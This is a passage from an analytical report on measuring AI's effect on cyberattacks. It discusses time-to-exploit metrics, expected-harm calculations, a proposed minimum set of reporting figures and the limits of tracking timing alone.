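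Timing affects expected harm most directly through the number of attempts per year. Suppose 20 attackers each make 5 attempts a year, one in ten attempts succeeds and each success causes $2 million of harm. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If each attempt takes 73 days, including 5 to develop an exploit, making exploit development ten times faster shortens an attempt to 68.5 days. Each attacker can then make 5.3 attempts a year, which raises the expected harm to $21.3 million. Doubling the number of attackers instead would raise it to $40 million.

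An earlier campaign can also raise the chance of success, because fewer targets have the patch. With a patch half-life of 43 days, 62% of machines are unpatched on day 30, compared with 92% on day 5. If the chance of success rises in proportion, moving the campaign from day 30 to day 5 raises it from 10% to 15%, and the expected harm from $20 million to $30 million. None of the four factors is a date, so analysts would have to account for timing when they estimate the chance of success.

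### A minimum set of figures

Anyone who reports on whether AI is changing cyberattacks should give at least these figures:

1. For a new model, the share of test flaws it exploits within fixed limits on time and cost, including all failed runs, along with what the agent had to start with.
2. For each quarter or year, the number and share of new flaws exploited within 7, 31 and 90 days, with zero-days listed separately.
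3. For each widely attacked flaw, the time-to-campaign with its threshold and type of evidence, or "not reached".
4. For the same flaw, the size of the fleet and the shares patched and compromised on a few fixed days.
5. The number of separate attackers, the number of confirmed victims and the loss per victim.

Judging the harm requires knowing the size of the fleet and the victims' losses, and both are unknown even in the well-documented PaperCut case.

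### The case against relying on timing

Timing may be the wrong thing to track if AI mainly increases the number of attackers or the harm each attack does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines the risk from cyber offence as enabling large, sophisticated attacks, for example by lowering the barriers to entry or increasing the potential impact. Either could happen without attackers becoming faster. If ten times as many people could run a ransomware operation at today's pace, the harm could rise tenfold.

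Time-to-first-exploit would fall if more attackers were trying, even if none of them worked faster. Suppose each attacker's delay follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 50 days and the attackers work independently. The average time to the first exploit is then 50/n days for n attackers, which is 5 days with 10 attackers and 12 hours with 100. An analyst could easily mistake that drop for a tenfold increase in attackers' speed.

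A rise in the harm per attack might not show up in any of the three metrics. The PaperCut attacker took over the whole network at only 12 organisations. If better AI had raised that to 120, the dates of the first exploit and the campaign, and the number of compromised PaperCut servers, could all have stayed the same.

The number of attackers and the damage per attack are harder to measure than the time to exploitation. Murray and colleagues found that experts disagreed much more about such quantities than about an attack's chance of success. Counting attackers requires investigators to tell groups apart, and measuring losses requires victims to disclose them. Exploitation dates are flawed, but they are already available for thousands of vulnerabilities and are directly relevant to how quickly organisations need to patch. A decision about releasing a model also needs estimates of how many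 more people could carry out attacks and how much damage each could do, even if those estimates have wide ranges.
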